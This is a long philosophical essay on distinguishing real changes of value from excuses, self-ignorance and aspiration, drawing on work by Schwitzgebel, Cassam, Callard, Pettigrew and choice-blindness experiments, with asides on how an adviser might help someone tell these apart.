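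The step needs another premise, that morality never requires anything this hard. We can test whether the user accepts that premise in a case where he doesn't benefit from it. Suppose a factory owner would be ruined if he stopped poisoning a river. If the user thinks the owner must stop anyway, he doesn't accept the premise in general. He might answer that morality can demand more of the owner because harming people is worse than failing to help them. That would be a good answer, and it would suggest that his moral view has changed.

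Sometimes "too hard for me" is a reason to give less even if a person's values haven't changed. If someone would give 40% of his income for one year and then quit in exhaustion, he would give 0.4 of a year's income in total. If he could keep up 10% for thirty years, he would give three years' income. A utilitarian could recommend the smaller percentage because it would lead him to give more overall.

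Lang would have the adviser ask the user what he felt when he heard the advice, what in it he finds too demanding, and whether he has met demands that once seemed excessive. His answers may show that he believes people must prevent serious harm only when doing so requires little sacrifice. That is a recognizable moral position, and he could have reached it honestly even though it saves him money.

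### Four signs of an excuse

If a desire produced someone's new value, we can predict some of its features. Each of them also turns up in real changes.

A value change that is an excuse is likely to appear while the desire is strong or soon after the act it excuses, so changes at those times deserve more scrutiny. Lang would ask for more justification when a change is abrupt, large and poorly motivated. But people also learn what a principle requires when they have to act on it. A young doctor who believes in always telling patients the whole truth might keep a hopeless prognosis from a frightened man and decide that evening that she was right. Her change of mind comes straight after a lapse, but treating him may have taught her something she could not have learned by studying ethics.

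A value revised to excuse a lapse should also permit the tempting act and little else. Someone who wants to eat stew needs a view that permits only that, whereas a view she reached by thinking about animals would probably have other consequences, some of them unwelcome. But a view that permits only what tempts someone can still have a respectable reason behind it. For example, a vegetarian who loves oysters may decide that she can eat them because they have no brain and probably feel nothing.

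If the new value was only an excuse, the old judgment should come back once the temptation has passed. This is probably the best of the four signs in the vegetarian's case, because an adviser can check it without arguing with her. But some real changes don't last either. A soldier guarding a prisoner may come to see that it would be wrong to shoot him, then return to his old view after a week among his comrades. His better view didn't last, but that doesn't make it an excuse. An excuse can also outlast the temptation, especially if admitting the lapse would be embarrassing.

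Finally, a person making an excuse may refuse to extend it to others. If the vegetarian thinks she may eat the stew but would condemn another vegetarian for doing the same, she probably hasn't changed her mind about meat. This test works well for moral views, which usually apply to anyone in the same position, but less well for personal ideals. A pianist who comes to value free evenings more than practice may still urge equally gifted pupils to practise. Lang borrows the idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, neither option is better, and the person has to decide for herself what to stand for. The pianist can make such a choice without thinking her pupils should make the same one.

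Some excuses would show none of the four signs. If the vegetarian keeps to her excuse for years, applies it to everyone, and comes to feel and reason in line with it, it has become one of her values, whatever its origin. Whether other people should respect a value that began as an excuse is a question about legitimacy.

An adviser that can't tell whether she is making an excuse doesn't have to decide during dinner. On Holton's account, a resolution gives her a reason not to reopen the question while the temptation lasts, and she can still revise her values later. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that an intention not to reconsider is as vulnerable to temptation as the resolution it protects. An adviser can help because the stew doesn't tempt it. It could remind her that she had meant to leave the question alone at dinner, and offer to discuss it in the morning. If her values really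 have changed, she misses only one bowl of stew by waiting. But some decisions can't wait, as when Huck had to answer the slave hunters on the spot.

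## Self-ignorance: being wrong about what one values

People who act against a value they claim to hold need an excuse only if they actually held it. Suppose the vegetarian gave up meat at nineteen because her housemates had. She learned to explain her diet as concern for animals and has believed that explanation ever since, but she has never felt or done much else on their behalf. When she eats the stew, she may just be finding out that she never cared about animals as much as she said, but an adviser that sees her eat it will suspect a lapse or an excuse.

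### Four kinds of self-ignorance

A person can hold a value without noticing it. Imagine a man who says he doesn't care about tradition. When his sisters suggest skipping the family's New Year dinner, he argues with them, offers to cook, and thinks he is right to be annoyed. He treats the custom as worth keeping, but he has never thought of it that way and would tell an adviser that he just likes the food.

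A person can also profess a value that does not guide them. Schwitzgebel offers himself as an example in *Self-Ignorance* (2012). He says he values family over work, and whenever he thinks about it, being a good father seems vastly more important than writing papers. Yet he leaves for work early, comes home late, thinks about philosophy on family holidays, and is more elated by his rising prestige than by his son's successes at school. He presumably does value his family, but he may be mistaken about whether he values it more than his work.

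Self-deception also involves a motive for the mistake. A donor believes that he supports a museum because he loves art. He rarely goes to exhibitions, all his gifts put his name on a wall, and whenever a curator proposes an anonymous gift he finds some fault with the project. He would be ashamed to care so much about prestige, so he explains away evidence that he would easily interpret in someone else's case. Motives like his don't always lead to flattering mistakes. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire notes that they can distort people's views of themselves in many directions.

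Finally, there may be no settled fact about what a person values. Schwitzgebel describes Ralph, a philosophy professor who argues sincerely that men and women are equally intelligent. But Ralph is more surprised by an insightful comment when a woman makes it, and he needs more evidence to be convinced that a female job applicant is clever. Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that Ralph believes the sexes are equally intelligent or that he doesn't. Values can be mixed in the same way, and Ralph's mistake is to think that his own case is clear.

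### How self-ignorance passes for akrasia

Akrasia and self-ignorance can look the same because in both cases a person says one thing and does another. But akrasia requires acting against one's better judgment. If the vegetarian has never cared about animals and sees no other reason to decline the stew, she will probably conclude at the table that she may as well eat it. Eating it then conflicts with how she describes herself, but not with her judgment about what to do.

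Her judgment can differ from her values, though. She might feel nothing for animals and still conclude, because she finds the arguments convincing, that she ought to decline the stew. If she then eats it, she is akratic, even though she doesn't care about animals. So an adviser that discovers she never cared about animals still has to ask what she concluded about this meal.

Confusing akrasia with self-ignorance leads to bad help. An adviser that diagnoses akrasia will suggest ways for her to resist temptation, and if they work, she will get better at serving a value she doesn't have. The man who insists on the New Year dinner says that tradition means nothing to him, so an adviser that believed him would suggest he let his sisters cancel the dinner.

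### Making up one's mind or looking at the evidence

If someone asks whether you think it will rain tomorrow, you think about the weather, not about yourself. In his 2001 book *Authority and Estrangement*, Richard Moran argued that this is how people normally know their own attitudes. It is up to each person to settle what she believes by considering the reasons, so when she makes up her mind about the rain, she also knows what she believes. On this view, the man with the sisters should ask whether family customs are worth keeping up. If he concludes that they are, he doesn't need to study his past behaviour to find out whether he values them.

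Schwitzgebel accepts a version of this for small matters, like preferring vanilla ice cream to chocolate or believing that it seldom rains in California in April. Such attitudes affect only a narrow range of behaviour. A central value is supposed to show in a person's feelings, habits and unguarded reactions across most of her life, and she cannot check whether it does by thinking about whether the value is good.

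In his 2014 book *Self-Knowledge for Humans*, Quassim Cassam argued that people need evidence to know their own values. As Giubilini and colleagues explain his view, this evidence includes past choices and "internal promptings", Krista Lawlor's phrase for things like feelings and imaginings. The man could notice how annoyed he was, or that he was already planning the menu in November. His sisters could notice some of this too, and might see the pattern before he does. In a draft chapter, *The Value of Self-Knowledge*, Cassam treats various kinds of self-ignorance as inevitable and normal.

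Schwitzgebel agrees with most of Cassam's book, but in a commentary, *The Intrinsic Value of Self-Knowledge*, he wonders what Cassam means by "inference". The worry is reasonable, because if the man loses his temper and realizes at once that the dinner matters to him, it seems odd to say that he worked it out. But he still learned it from his outburst, so Cassam's main point holds.

Which view is right depends partly on what valuing is. If a person's values are what she would defend on cool reflection, as Watson held in 1975, then thinking about what is worth defending is an excellent way to discover them. On Scheffler's account, valuing something also requires certain emotions. A person can make up her mind that something is worthwhile, but she can't decide in the same way to be sad when she loses it. Moran's method therefore seems best suited to judgments, and Cassam's to values.

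Evidence helps only if people read it correctly. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed philosophy professors, 66% of whom estimated that they answered at least 98% of emails from students. The researchers then sent the professors emails that appeared to come from undergraduates. Those who had claimed to answer at least 98% answered 64% of these emails, and the others answered 57%. Self-reports accounted for about 1% of the variation in reply rates. Someone who infers her values from a flattering memory of her conduct will probably reach a flattering conclusion, though the study does not show that the professors didn't value their students.

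### Experiments on why people choose

The best-known evidence against self-knowledge comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one study, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 review, still treats it as established that people report plausible theories of what caused their behaviour, but in a narrower form than the original paper suggested.

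The shoppers were wrong about why they chose the stockings they did, which is one kind of self-ignorance, but they were not obviously wrong about what they valued. They wanted good stockings, and none of them valued a pair for being on the right.

In a more encouraging study, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five experiments in which people chose between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent, and then reported how they thought they had decided. The researchers compared these reports with the decision processes they had identified using computational models. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports that people described their own choices more accurately than informed observers did. This is closer to a test of values, because the weight someone gives to a garden or a short commute reflects what they care about. It is still an easy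 case, because few people are ashamed of such preferences.

### Choice blindness for moral attitudes

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people would notice if someone reversed their moral opinions. They recruited 160 people in a park and gave each a clipboard with twelve statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). The statements were general principles for 81 people and current controversies for the other 79, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

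The first page had a lightly glued slip over some of the statements. When people folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have strongly agreed that governments should be permitted to. The experimenter asked people to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which were now reversed.

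Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, including those they claimed only afterwards to have noticed, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. They noticed more reversals when they had a strong opinion, but still missed 31% when they had originally chosen 1 or 9. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged the recorded explanations. Counting only unanimous judgments, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

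Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that opinions people can lose this easily aren't real, because that would mean half of Swedes had no articulated attitudes on the most visible moral issues of the day. Many of the answers have a less drastic explanation. One of the principles concerns whether protecting people's integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. Someone who values both but has no settled ranking can speak sincerely for either side. The participants who defended surveillance may have cared about safety all along. If so, the experiment shows that people are often unsure how their values compare, as Schwitzgebel is about family and work, but not that they are wrong about having those values.

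### How long the effect lasts

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) ran two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, for *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. Participants used a tablet to rate their agreement with political proposals from 0 to 100. The tablet then moved two of their answers to the other side of the midpoint. Some participants only had to read out and confirm the displayed answers, while others also had to explain them. Everyone rated the same proposals again on paper, first within minutes and then about a week later.

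Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. A week later, their views on those proposals were still about 10 points closer to the false answer if they had only confirmed it, and about 20 points closer if they had argued for it. In the first experiment, 41% of these later ratings were on the opposite side of the scale from the original, compared with 12% for answers the tablet had not altered. In the second, the figures were 47% and 17%.

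These numbers are higher than the average effect, because people who accepted a false answer had been less confident to begin with. A fairer comparison includes the answers people corrected, since the tablet chose at random which ones to alter. On this measure, the shift after a week was small, about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second, but it came from a single false answer.

Strandberg and colleagues think the participants were reasoning sensibly from odd evidence. The participants took what they had apparently said as a sign of what they thought, much as Cassam's account would suggest. The study concerned specific policies, and Strandberg and colleagues say little is known about how false feedback about values would affect later attitudes or behaviour.

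### Did people really fail to notice?

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people in such experiments notice the switch and keep quiet. They showed 41 people pairs of photographs on a computer, asked which was more beautiful, and sometimes presented the rejected photograph as the chosen one. People mentioned 56% of the switches at the time. Afterwards, they identified 83% of the switches they had not mentioned, with few false alarms. Their pupils also widened when the wrong photograph appeared, whether or not they said anything. Some had assumed they pressed the wrong key, and others thought the switch was part of the experiment.

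A second experiment used black-and-white photographs of faces, and its 23 participants later identified only 29% of the switches they had let pass. Unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, and the first choice-blindness experiment had used them too. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014) reports that 70% of the switches in that first experiment were still undetected when it ended.

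Grassi and colleagues did not test moral opinions, and people may be worse at remembering a number on a scale than a photograph. Still, the findings are a good reason to doubt that people who don't mention an error have failed to notice it. They explain the political results less well, because people who had noticed an error without mentioning it would have had little reason to repeat it on paper a week later, unless they had changed their minds in the meantime, as Grassi and colleagues suggest some do.

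### When other people know better

Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, asked which traits people judge better in themselves and which their friends judge better. Each of 165 participants rated their own personality, and four friends and up to four strangers rated it too. The participants then took behavioural tests, and Vazire compared all the ratings with how they behaved. People were the best judges of their own anxiety, which is hard to see from outside, while friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect, which people badly want to have. All three groups judged talkativeness and similar traits about equally well.

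Later research found a similar pattern for abilities. *Believing in one's abilities* (2022) reports that other people often judged a person's verbal intelligence more accurately than the person did, but knew less than she did about how well she understood herself and others. In a grant summary published by Grantome, Vazire called her evidence on strongly desirable and undesirable traits preliminary.

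None of these studies measured values, and it is hard to predict from the model who judges them best. Values are partly hidden from others, which gives the person herself an advantage, but people also want to have admirable values, which gives her friends one. Replying to commentators at the National Humanities Center (2010), Vazire suggested that the best judges of such mixed traits are probably people very close to the person being judged.

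People close to us have their own biases, however. Vazire told the Association for Psychological Science that her team had mostly stopped asking parents for ratings, because they all described their children as brilliant and charming. Similarly, a husband who cooks separate meals for the vegetarian may know better than anyone what she cares about, but he would also like her to eat meat, which could bias his judgment.

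### Can an outsider correct a sincere avowal?

All this assumes that a person who states her values is describing values she already has. One could object that her statement partly creates them. When a man promises at his wedding to put his wife first, nobody checks his past behavior to see whether the statement is accurate. If sincere statements help to create values, perhaps an outsider is in no position to correct them.

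The view that avowals settle what people value has some support. Giubilini and colleagues point out that people often don't know what their values are before they make the choices that express or shape them. The political experiments suggest that defending an opinion can strengthen it even when the person never held it before. But when participants returned a week later, more than half of the accepted answers were back on their original side or had never left it. If avowals settled what people value, some participants would have changed their values twice in a week because of the experiment.

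An avowal also cannot settle what someone valued in the past. If the vegetarian says she has *never* cared about animals, she is making a claim about her history, and her sincerity doesn't make it true. A friend who remembers her crying outside a slaughterhouse could reasonably tell her she is wrong, and an adviser that had kept her old messages might be able to as well.

A person's authority over what she values is greatest where there is no settled fact about it. Ralph can't rid himself of sexism by announcing that he is free of it, but he can decide which side of his divided attitude to endorse. If he then starts marking essays with the names hidden and doubting his first impressions, his avowal is beginning to come true. If nothing else changes, a colleague can fairly say he hasn't yet become the person he described.

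Outsiders should also be wary of their own preferences when judging what someone really values. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (2025) describes earlier studies in which people were more likely to attribute a change to someone's "true self" if they thought it was for the better, and their politics influenced which changes they saw that way.

An outsider can sometimes correct what a person says she has valued, and can offer evidence about what she values now, but cannot decide for her what she will stand for. If she is content with her mistake, whether the outsider should speak up is a separate question. In his commentary on Cassam, Schwitzgebel reports that Cassam values self-knowledge only for its benefits, such as helping people get what they want, but Schwitzgebel thinks lacking it is bad even for someone who is happy.

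### Telling self-ignorance from akrasia

The signs depend on which mistake the person is making. The table compares akrasia with the two simplest kinds of self-ignorance.

| What to look at | Akrasia | A professed value that does not guide her | A value she has not noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| When her conduct departs from what she says | Mostly when temptation is near | Also when nothing tempts her | Whenever the value is at stake |
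| How she feels about it | Guilty, even if nobody knows | Untroubled, unless somebody sees | Surprised by how much she minds |
| How she reacts to a record of her conduct | She knew already | She is surprised or disputes it | She is surprised, then often recognizes herself |
| What she does when the temptation goes away | She acts as she said she would | Much the same as before | Much the same as before |

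Schwitzgebel points out that many people who profess to believe in an all-seeing God do things in private that they would never do in front of a neighbour, and feel remorse only when other people might condemn them.

Self-deception is harder to spot, because the person may feel guilty and may have an explanation for everything on the record. Those explanations can still reveal the self-deception, as when the donor keeps changing his objections to anonymous gifts but always reaches the same conclusion. If there is no settled fact about what a person values, the signs will stay mixed however long anyone watches.

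Davidson's question of why she ate the stew rather than declining it is less useful here than it was for akrasia, because a self-ignorant person may answer it fluently. In the clipboard experiment, raters' estimates of people's positions matched the reversed answers at least as closely as the genuine ones. Someone's good reasons for a view are therefore weak evidence that she held it before she was asked.

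Changing the situation would reveal more. The host could put a vegetable stew that smells just as good beside the meat one. An akratic vegetarian should take the vegetable stew with relief, while a woman who has never cared about animals might take either. But if she has told everyone at the table that she is a vegetarian, she will probably choose the vegetables too, so what she orders when she eats alone would be better evidence.

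## Aspiration: acting on a value not yet fully grasped

A woman who declines meat even when she eats alone may still have trouble saying why. She may be trying to acquire a new value. Suppose a friend's way of talking about animals has impressed her, and she suspects the friend sees something she has missed. She feels little for the animal in the stew, but she would like to become someone who cares about it, and she declines partly for that reason.

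It is hard to see how this could be a good reason. If she already cares enough about animals to justify the effort, she has little of the value left to acquire, and if she doesn't, it is unclear why she should make the effort.

### Choosing an experience that will change one's values

The philosopher L. A. Paul made a related puzzle famous in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. One of her favourite cases is deciding whether to have a child. People usually try to choose by imagining how each option would turn out and asking which they would value most. In Phi Beta Kappa's *Lebowitz Award Winners on How We Reason in Moments of Transformation*, a podcast conversation with Callard, Paul describes two obstacles to choosing this way. A person may be unable to appreciate an experience in advance, and the experience may change what she cares about. Even if a woman could forecast motherhood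 perfectly, she would still wonder whether to judge it by her current values or by those she would have as a mother. Callard adds that choosing between a new car and a vacation doesn't raise this problem, because neither will change anyone's fundamental values.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a way to use both sets of values. He had struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He treats a person as a group of selves who live at different times, with the present self choosing on behalf of them all. The value of an outcome is then a weighted average:

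value = (past weight × past value) + (present weight × present value) + (future weight × future value)

The weights add up to 1. Suppose a woman is thinking of adopting. In her twenties she worked long hours to save for a life of travel, which she still mildly prefers to parenthood, but she expects to love being a parent if she becomes one. With invented numbers, and leaving out uncertainty, her selves might value the two outcomes like this:

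| | Past self | Present self | Future self, if she takes this option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Don't adopt | 8 | 6 | 6 |

If the weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, adopting scores 5.6 and not adopting scores 6.4. If she ignores her past self and gives her present self 0.4 and her future self 0.6, adopting scores 7.0 and not adopting scores 6.0.

Her choice therefore depends on the weights. Pettigrew argues that she must give some weight to her future selves, because her choice affects them, and perhaps to past selves who made sacrifices that benefit her now. He compares this with a young woman who considers her late grandmother's wishes because her grandmother gave up a great deal for her education. But he admits in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) that these duties do not fix exact weights, so she is left without an answer in close cases like this one.

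The numbers also have to share a scale, because averaging them otherwise would be like averaging Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures. The result can also depend on how finely she describes the outcomes. In one of Pettigrew's examples, adopting a girl called Sophie scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. When he divides adoption into the cases where Sophie turns out to be an introvert or an extrovert, adopting scores 0. His remedy is to describe each outcome in enough detail to cover everything that any of the person's selves would care about, which is hard for someone who does not yet know what she would care about as a parent.

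### The music student

Pettigrew treats a person's future values as a forecast and asks how much they should count now. Callard asks how the person comes to have them. *Aspiration*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of Callard's 2018 book of that name, explains that she rejects the idea that people make a single decision to be changed. As Thomason (2019) summarises her view in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, people considering parenthood imagine it, read about it and watch other people's children. They decide to become parents partway through this process, when they have already begun to learn what parents value.

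Callard uses "aspiration" for learning to hold a value one doesn't yet fully grasp. Her main example is a student in a music appreciation class. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, names her Jane and contrasts her with Brad, who wants only a good grade and would take a shortcut that taught him nothing about music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would refuse the shortcut because she wants to learn to love music. She doesn't love it yet, so she promises herself chocolate if she listens a little longer, and daydreams about walking into a concert hall as someone who enjoys being there.

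If Jane said she was listening only because music is valuable in itself, she would be pretending to love it more than she does. If she mentioned only the grade, she would sound like Brad. If she gave both as separate reasons, she would sound like a music lover who also wants a grade. Callard concludes that Jane has one reason with two faces, and in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) she introduced the term "proleptic" for such reasons. The near face is whatever already appeals to Jane, such as the grade or the chocolate. The far face is the value of music as she will understand it once she has learned to hear it. In remarks on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2018), Callard says that when such a student talks about the intrinsic value of classical music, her words are "a little bit hollow", and she cannot add much if someone asks for more.

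Callard (2018) explains in the chapter *The Problem of Self-Creation* why aspirants depend so heavily on teachers. A patient who only wants a cure can leave medical knowledge to her doctor, but Jane's whole aim is to appreciate music herself, so she can't leave that to her teacher. She also can't reliably judge her own progress, because that takes the ear she is trying to develop. She relies on people who already love music, and does so less as she improves, like a child learning to ride a bicycle.

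A person can struggle to become who they want to be without aspiring. Callard discusses an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown since his teens, chose more respectable careers because his parents disapproved, and then left Wall Street for clown school. He had to resist a lot of pressure, but he had little to learn about what he valued.

Ambition can take as much work as aspiration. Two medical students may work equally hard, one because she wants a secure career, whose value she already understands, and the other because she is trying to grasp what makes caring for patients worthwhile. Only the second is an aspirant, though the first may acquire the same values by accident.

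A person who drifts may acquire a value without working towards it. Thomason imagines getting up early to exercise because no other time is free. She starts waking early on other days too, enjoys the head start at work, and is surprised when someone calls her a morning person. But she had already noticed that early mornings put her in a good mood, so she had some grasp of the value and acted on it. Thomason suspects that philosophers, who tend to plan their lives, overestimate how often people set out to change their values. That seems fair, and an adviser that recognized only deliberate changes would miss many real ones.

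### Does an aspirant need a special kind of reason?

Katsafanas thinks ordinary reasons can explain what Jane does. He gives his own running as an example. He once hated it, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge, so he kept at it and came to love running itself. As it grew easier, a reason against it disappeared. He also discovered new pleasures, such as control over his fatigue. At every stage he had good enough reasons to run, and only the balance of reasons changed.

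Katsafanas adds that two aims often combine into something other than their sum. A skilled athlete who wants to win, but also to face people who might beat him, looks for opponents who are hard to beat but not unbeatable. People also pursue many goals they don't fully understand. Jane can at least say that music seems valuable to her and that people she respects love it, which Katsafanas considers a perfectly intelligible reason to take a class.

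Callard could reply that the runner was doing what she calls self-cultivation, like someone who joins a gym for her health. He used running to get things he already valued. But self-cultivation doesn't account for the pleasure he came to take in mastering his fatigue, which was new to him. Katsafanas is probably right that explaining aspiration doesn't require a new kind of reason. The two faces are still a useful description, because they predict what Jane would refuse.

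Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that Callard's aspirants hardly seem to want what they are pursuing. People learning to ski already get some of the pleasure of skiing, which motivates them to continue. Jane seems to have accepted that music is enjoyable without enjoying any of it. This is a good objection to the way Callard describes Jane, but aspiration does not have to be so joyless. A student can bribe herself to sit through the slow movement and still be moved by the finale. If no music ever moved her, it would be doubtful that she grasped its value even partially.

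### Working to end a conflict

For some aspirants, the new value opposes an outlook they already identify with. Callard mentions people who see their indifference to music as part of being unpretentious, and a bitter wife who feels she can respect herself only by withholding affection from her husband. These conflicts are intrinsic, so the person cannot settle them by weighing one side against the other.

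Akratic and enkratic people act despite such a conflict, which remains afterwards. Whether the vegetarian eats the stew or makes herself decline it, meat may look just as appetising tomorrow. An aspirant tries to change how it looks to her. She might volunteer at an animal sanctuary, learn to cook lentils well, and spend time with people who don't feel deprived at a barbecue. She will probably need self-control too, so one refusal can be both enkratic and aspirational. But she hopes to need less of it later as she comes to care more.

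Taking one side would not be enough, because judging that one ought to feel something does not tend to produce the feeling. In *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting with Robin Hanson, Callard says that people can test a belief by asking whether it is true and drop it if it isn't, but that they improve their values by coming to value something more fully, and other values may then become less prominent.

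As Wolfson points out, Callard concedes that she has not explained how a person comes to favour one side of an intrinsic conflict. This is a serious gap, because people could work equally hard toward either side. For example, someone who grew up among strict vegetarians might aspire to enjoy steak.

### Can people give themselves new values?

If aspiration is possible, people can bring about new values in themselves. Callard adapts an argument from the philosopher Galen Strawson, who was attacking moral responsibility, that seems to show they cannot:

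1. Any value a person acquires either follows rationally from the values she already has or does not.
2. If it follows from them, she has only worked out what she was already committed to, and has created nothing new.
3. If it does not follow from them, she had no reason of her own to adopt it, so it came to her by accident or through outside influence.
4. A value that came to her in that way is not her own doing.
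5. Therefore nobody creates new values in herself.

One might object to the second premise that working out a commitment can take years and transform a person's life. For example, someone who values her health may slowly come to value exercise. But then we can ask where she got her concern for health, and the same argument applies. If we keep tracing her values back, we reach a small child who was in no position to create anything.

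Callard finds two demands behind the argument. The old self and the new one must be connected, or the change would be random. The new self must also have a value that does not depend on the old one's values, or nothing would be new. These demands conflict only if the old self has to set the standard for the new one, as it does when a person keeps an earlier promise. In Callard's account, the later self sets the standard and the earlier self tries to live up to it. Jane hopes that the music lover she may become would approve of her, rather than approving of that future self in advance.

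In Callard's example, the student pinches herself to stay awake during a concert. On its own, the pinch is a sign that she does not appreciate the music. It makes sense as a response to the music only if it is a step towards listening without pinching. What Jane dimly hears now leads her to practise, and practice leads her to hear more. Callard claims that Jane's present reason is a good one because of the fuller understanding it leads to, not that the future causes the past.

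### Testing Callard's reply

This works less well for people who never acquire the value they aspire to. Suppose Jane loses her hearing in the second term. She never becomes the music lover who would have justified her months of listening, but it would be strange to say those months made no sense. Callard could say the standard is the person Jane was trying to become, whether or not she succeeded. But that person exists only in Jane's incomplete idea of her, so it is hard to see what appealing to that person adds to the idea.

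Callard considers the alternative that the value of music guided Jane all along. She replies that it guides Jane in a very odd way, through pinches and her wish for a teacher's approval, and that we can recognize this as guidance only by relating it to the way music guides the listener Jane is trying to become. That may be true, but other music lovers, such as Jane's teacher, could show us what such listening is like.

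A simpler reply to the paradox rejects the third premise. Jane already hears a little of what is good in music. That little gives her a reason of her own to listen more, but it does not tell her what she will find. Her later love of music need not follow from her present values, but it will not be an accident either. This reply does not require the later self to have any special authority. Hartman (2019), in another review titled *Aspiration*, finds the same reply in Callard as well.

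Callard's account of aspiration leaves some room for luck. She imagines someone who happens to end up in Osaka, where the food is exceptional, and develops a passion for fine cooking. He was lucky to be there, as Strawson could say, but luck does not explain the years he then spent training his palate. He is partly responsible for his new value, which is enough to distinguish him from someone who merely underwent a change.

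The later self's approval is also weak evidence that a change was for the better. In a later paper, Pettigrew discusses a worry that Paul and Cass Sunstein raised in 2019 about nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. If a nudge leads someone to an experience that changes her values, she may approve of the nudge afterwards only because the experience changed her. An aspirant could be in the same position. For example, a man who has worked for years to become a devoted cult member will probably be grateful that he did.

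### The aspiring gangster

If the cult has nothing of value to offer, Callard would deny that the man ever aspired. *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, the next chapter of her book, explains that aspiration is a kind of learning, and people cannot learn a value that does not exist. For the same reason, she thinks that nobody can aspire to be a gangster and that a would-be gangster is merely ambitious.

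Thomason worries that this makes the theory too moralistic. The singer Lemmy Kilmister said in 1975 that his band Motörhead would be "the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world". The band could work towards that by turning up their amps, practising to play faster and making their songs raunchier. It is hard to say what is good about being the dirtiest band, but Thomason thinks it is worth trying to become one. Wolfson argues that Callard needs only the idea of what a person values and how it shapes her world, and in that sense even the Mafia's code of silence can be a value.

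Thomason and Wolfson's view is better for telling kinds of value change apart. A recruit who dimly admires his gang's loyalty, learns from its older members and is ashamed of his own cowardice is doing much the same thing as Jane. On Callard's view, we would have to decide whether the gang's loyalty is worth anything before we could say whether he is aspiring, so people who disagreed about that would classify the same effort differently. An adviser could recognize that he is trying to acquire a value and still refuse to help.

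The restriction also makes Callard's account of responsibility lopsided. People deserve credit for their good values to the extent that they aspired to them. Since nobody can aspire to bad values, she blames people for those to the extent that they culpably failed to aspire to better ones. Hartman raises three objections:

- If people are responsible only for changes in themselves that they could reasonably foresee, aspirants may deserve no credit, because they don't know what they will come to value.
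- Callard says aspiration begins before the aspirant has any control over it, so people would get a little credit for something they did not do.
- Someone who becomes more virtuous by following a plan based on values she already has would get no credit, because this is self-cultivation.

The last objection, that Callard's view denies people credit for ordinary self-improvement, is the most damaging. She could avoid it by also giving credit for self-cultivation, but she would then have to give up the claim that credit depends on aspiration alone.

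### Recognizing an aspirant

Callard distinguishes trying to value something from pretending to value it. Thomason agrees that they differ but doubts that people can always tell which they are doing. A woman who takes up yoga may not know whether she feels relaxed or is just telling herself so. Her friends may suspect that she only thinks she ought to enjoy it.

We could ask whether she would accept the rewards without the learning, as Brad would. If she only wants praise for her healthy new life, a few good photographs might satisfy her. Over time, an aspirant should need less encouragement, while someone who is pretending will probably lose interest when nobody is watching. Early on, though, even a sincere aspirant may depend on an audience.

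Daydreams alone do not show that someone is only fantasising, because Jane has them too. According to Wolfson, Callard concedes that without some grip on a value, aspiration may turn into mere "flailing". Her example is Sydney Carton in *A Tale of Two Cities*, who cannot concretely picture himself as a different man. Jane's daydreams are more promising if they lead her to buy a ticket and find out what a concert is like. A fantasy that never leads to practice can stay the same for years, because nothing happens to correct it.

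An aspirant who slips is easy to mistake for someone who has failed to live up to a value she already holds. Someone who holds the value can often explain what is good about it, whereas an aspirant soon runs out of things to say and wishes she could say more. Callard told Phi Beta Kappa that aspirants characteristically feel insecure, and even ashamed, because they know that they don't know what they are doing. After eating meat, an akratic vegetarian might feel guilty about the animal, while an aspiring one might be more troubled by how little she felt.

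Davidson's question, why someone did one thing rather than the other, must therefore be used carefully with aspirants. An aspirant asked why she declined the stew rather than eating it may give an answer that sounds as thin as an excuse. An adviser that took this as a sign of insincerity would discourage her just when she needed help. It could instead ask what she hopes to understand better and whom she is learning from.

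Lang distinguishes two ways of giving up an aspiration, buckling under its weight and re-evaluating it. If Jane drops the class when the work gets hard, and can say no more about music than she could in September, she has probably buckled. If she has learned to follow a symphony and now finds the pieces she once admired bombastic, she may have good reason to stop, even if her teacher is disappointed.

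## What makes a newly acquired value legitimate

If Jane ends her music class in love with Schubert, few people would object to how it happened. Suppose her classmate Brad, who wanted only a good grade, comes to love Schubert just as much, but because a flatmate drugged his coffee. Brad's change is as real as Jane's. He buys concert tickets, cries at the slow movements, and defends classical music to his friends. His new value is the same as hers and so just as good, but something is wrong with the way he got it.

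Whether a value change is real, whether it came about legitimately and whether the new value is good are separate questions. Someone who reads widely, argues honestly and ends up despising disabled people may have changed legitimately but for the worse. Ammann borrows the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it concerns procedure, so a government that wins a fair election is legitimate even if its policies are poor.

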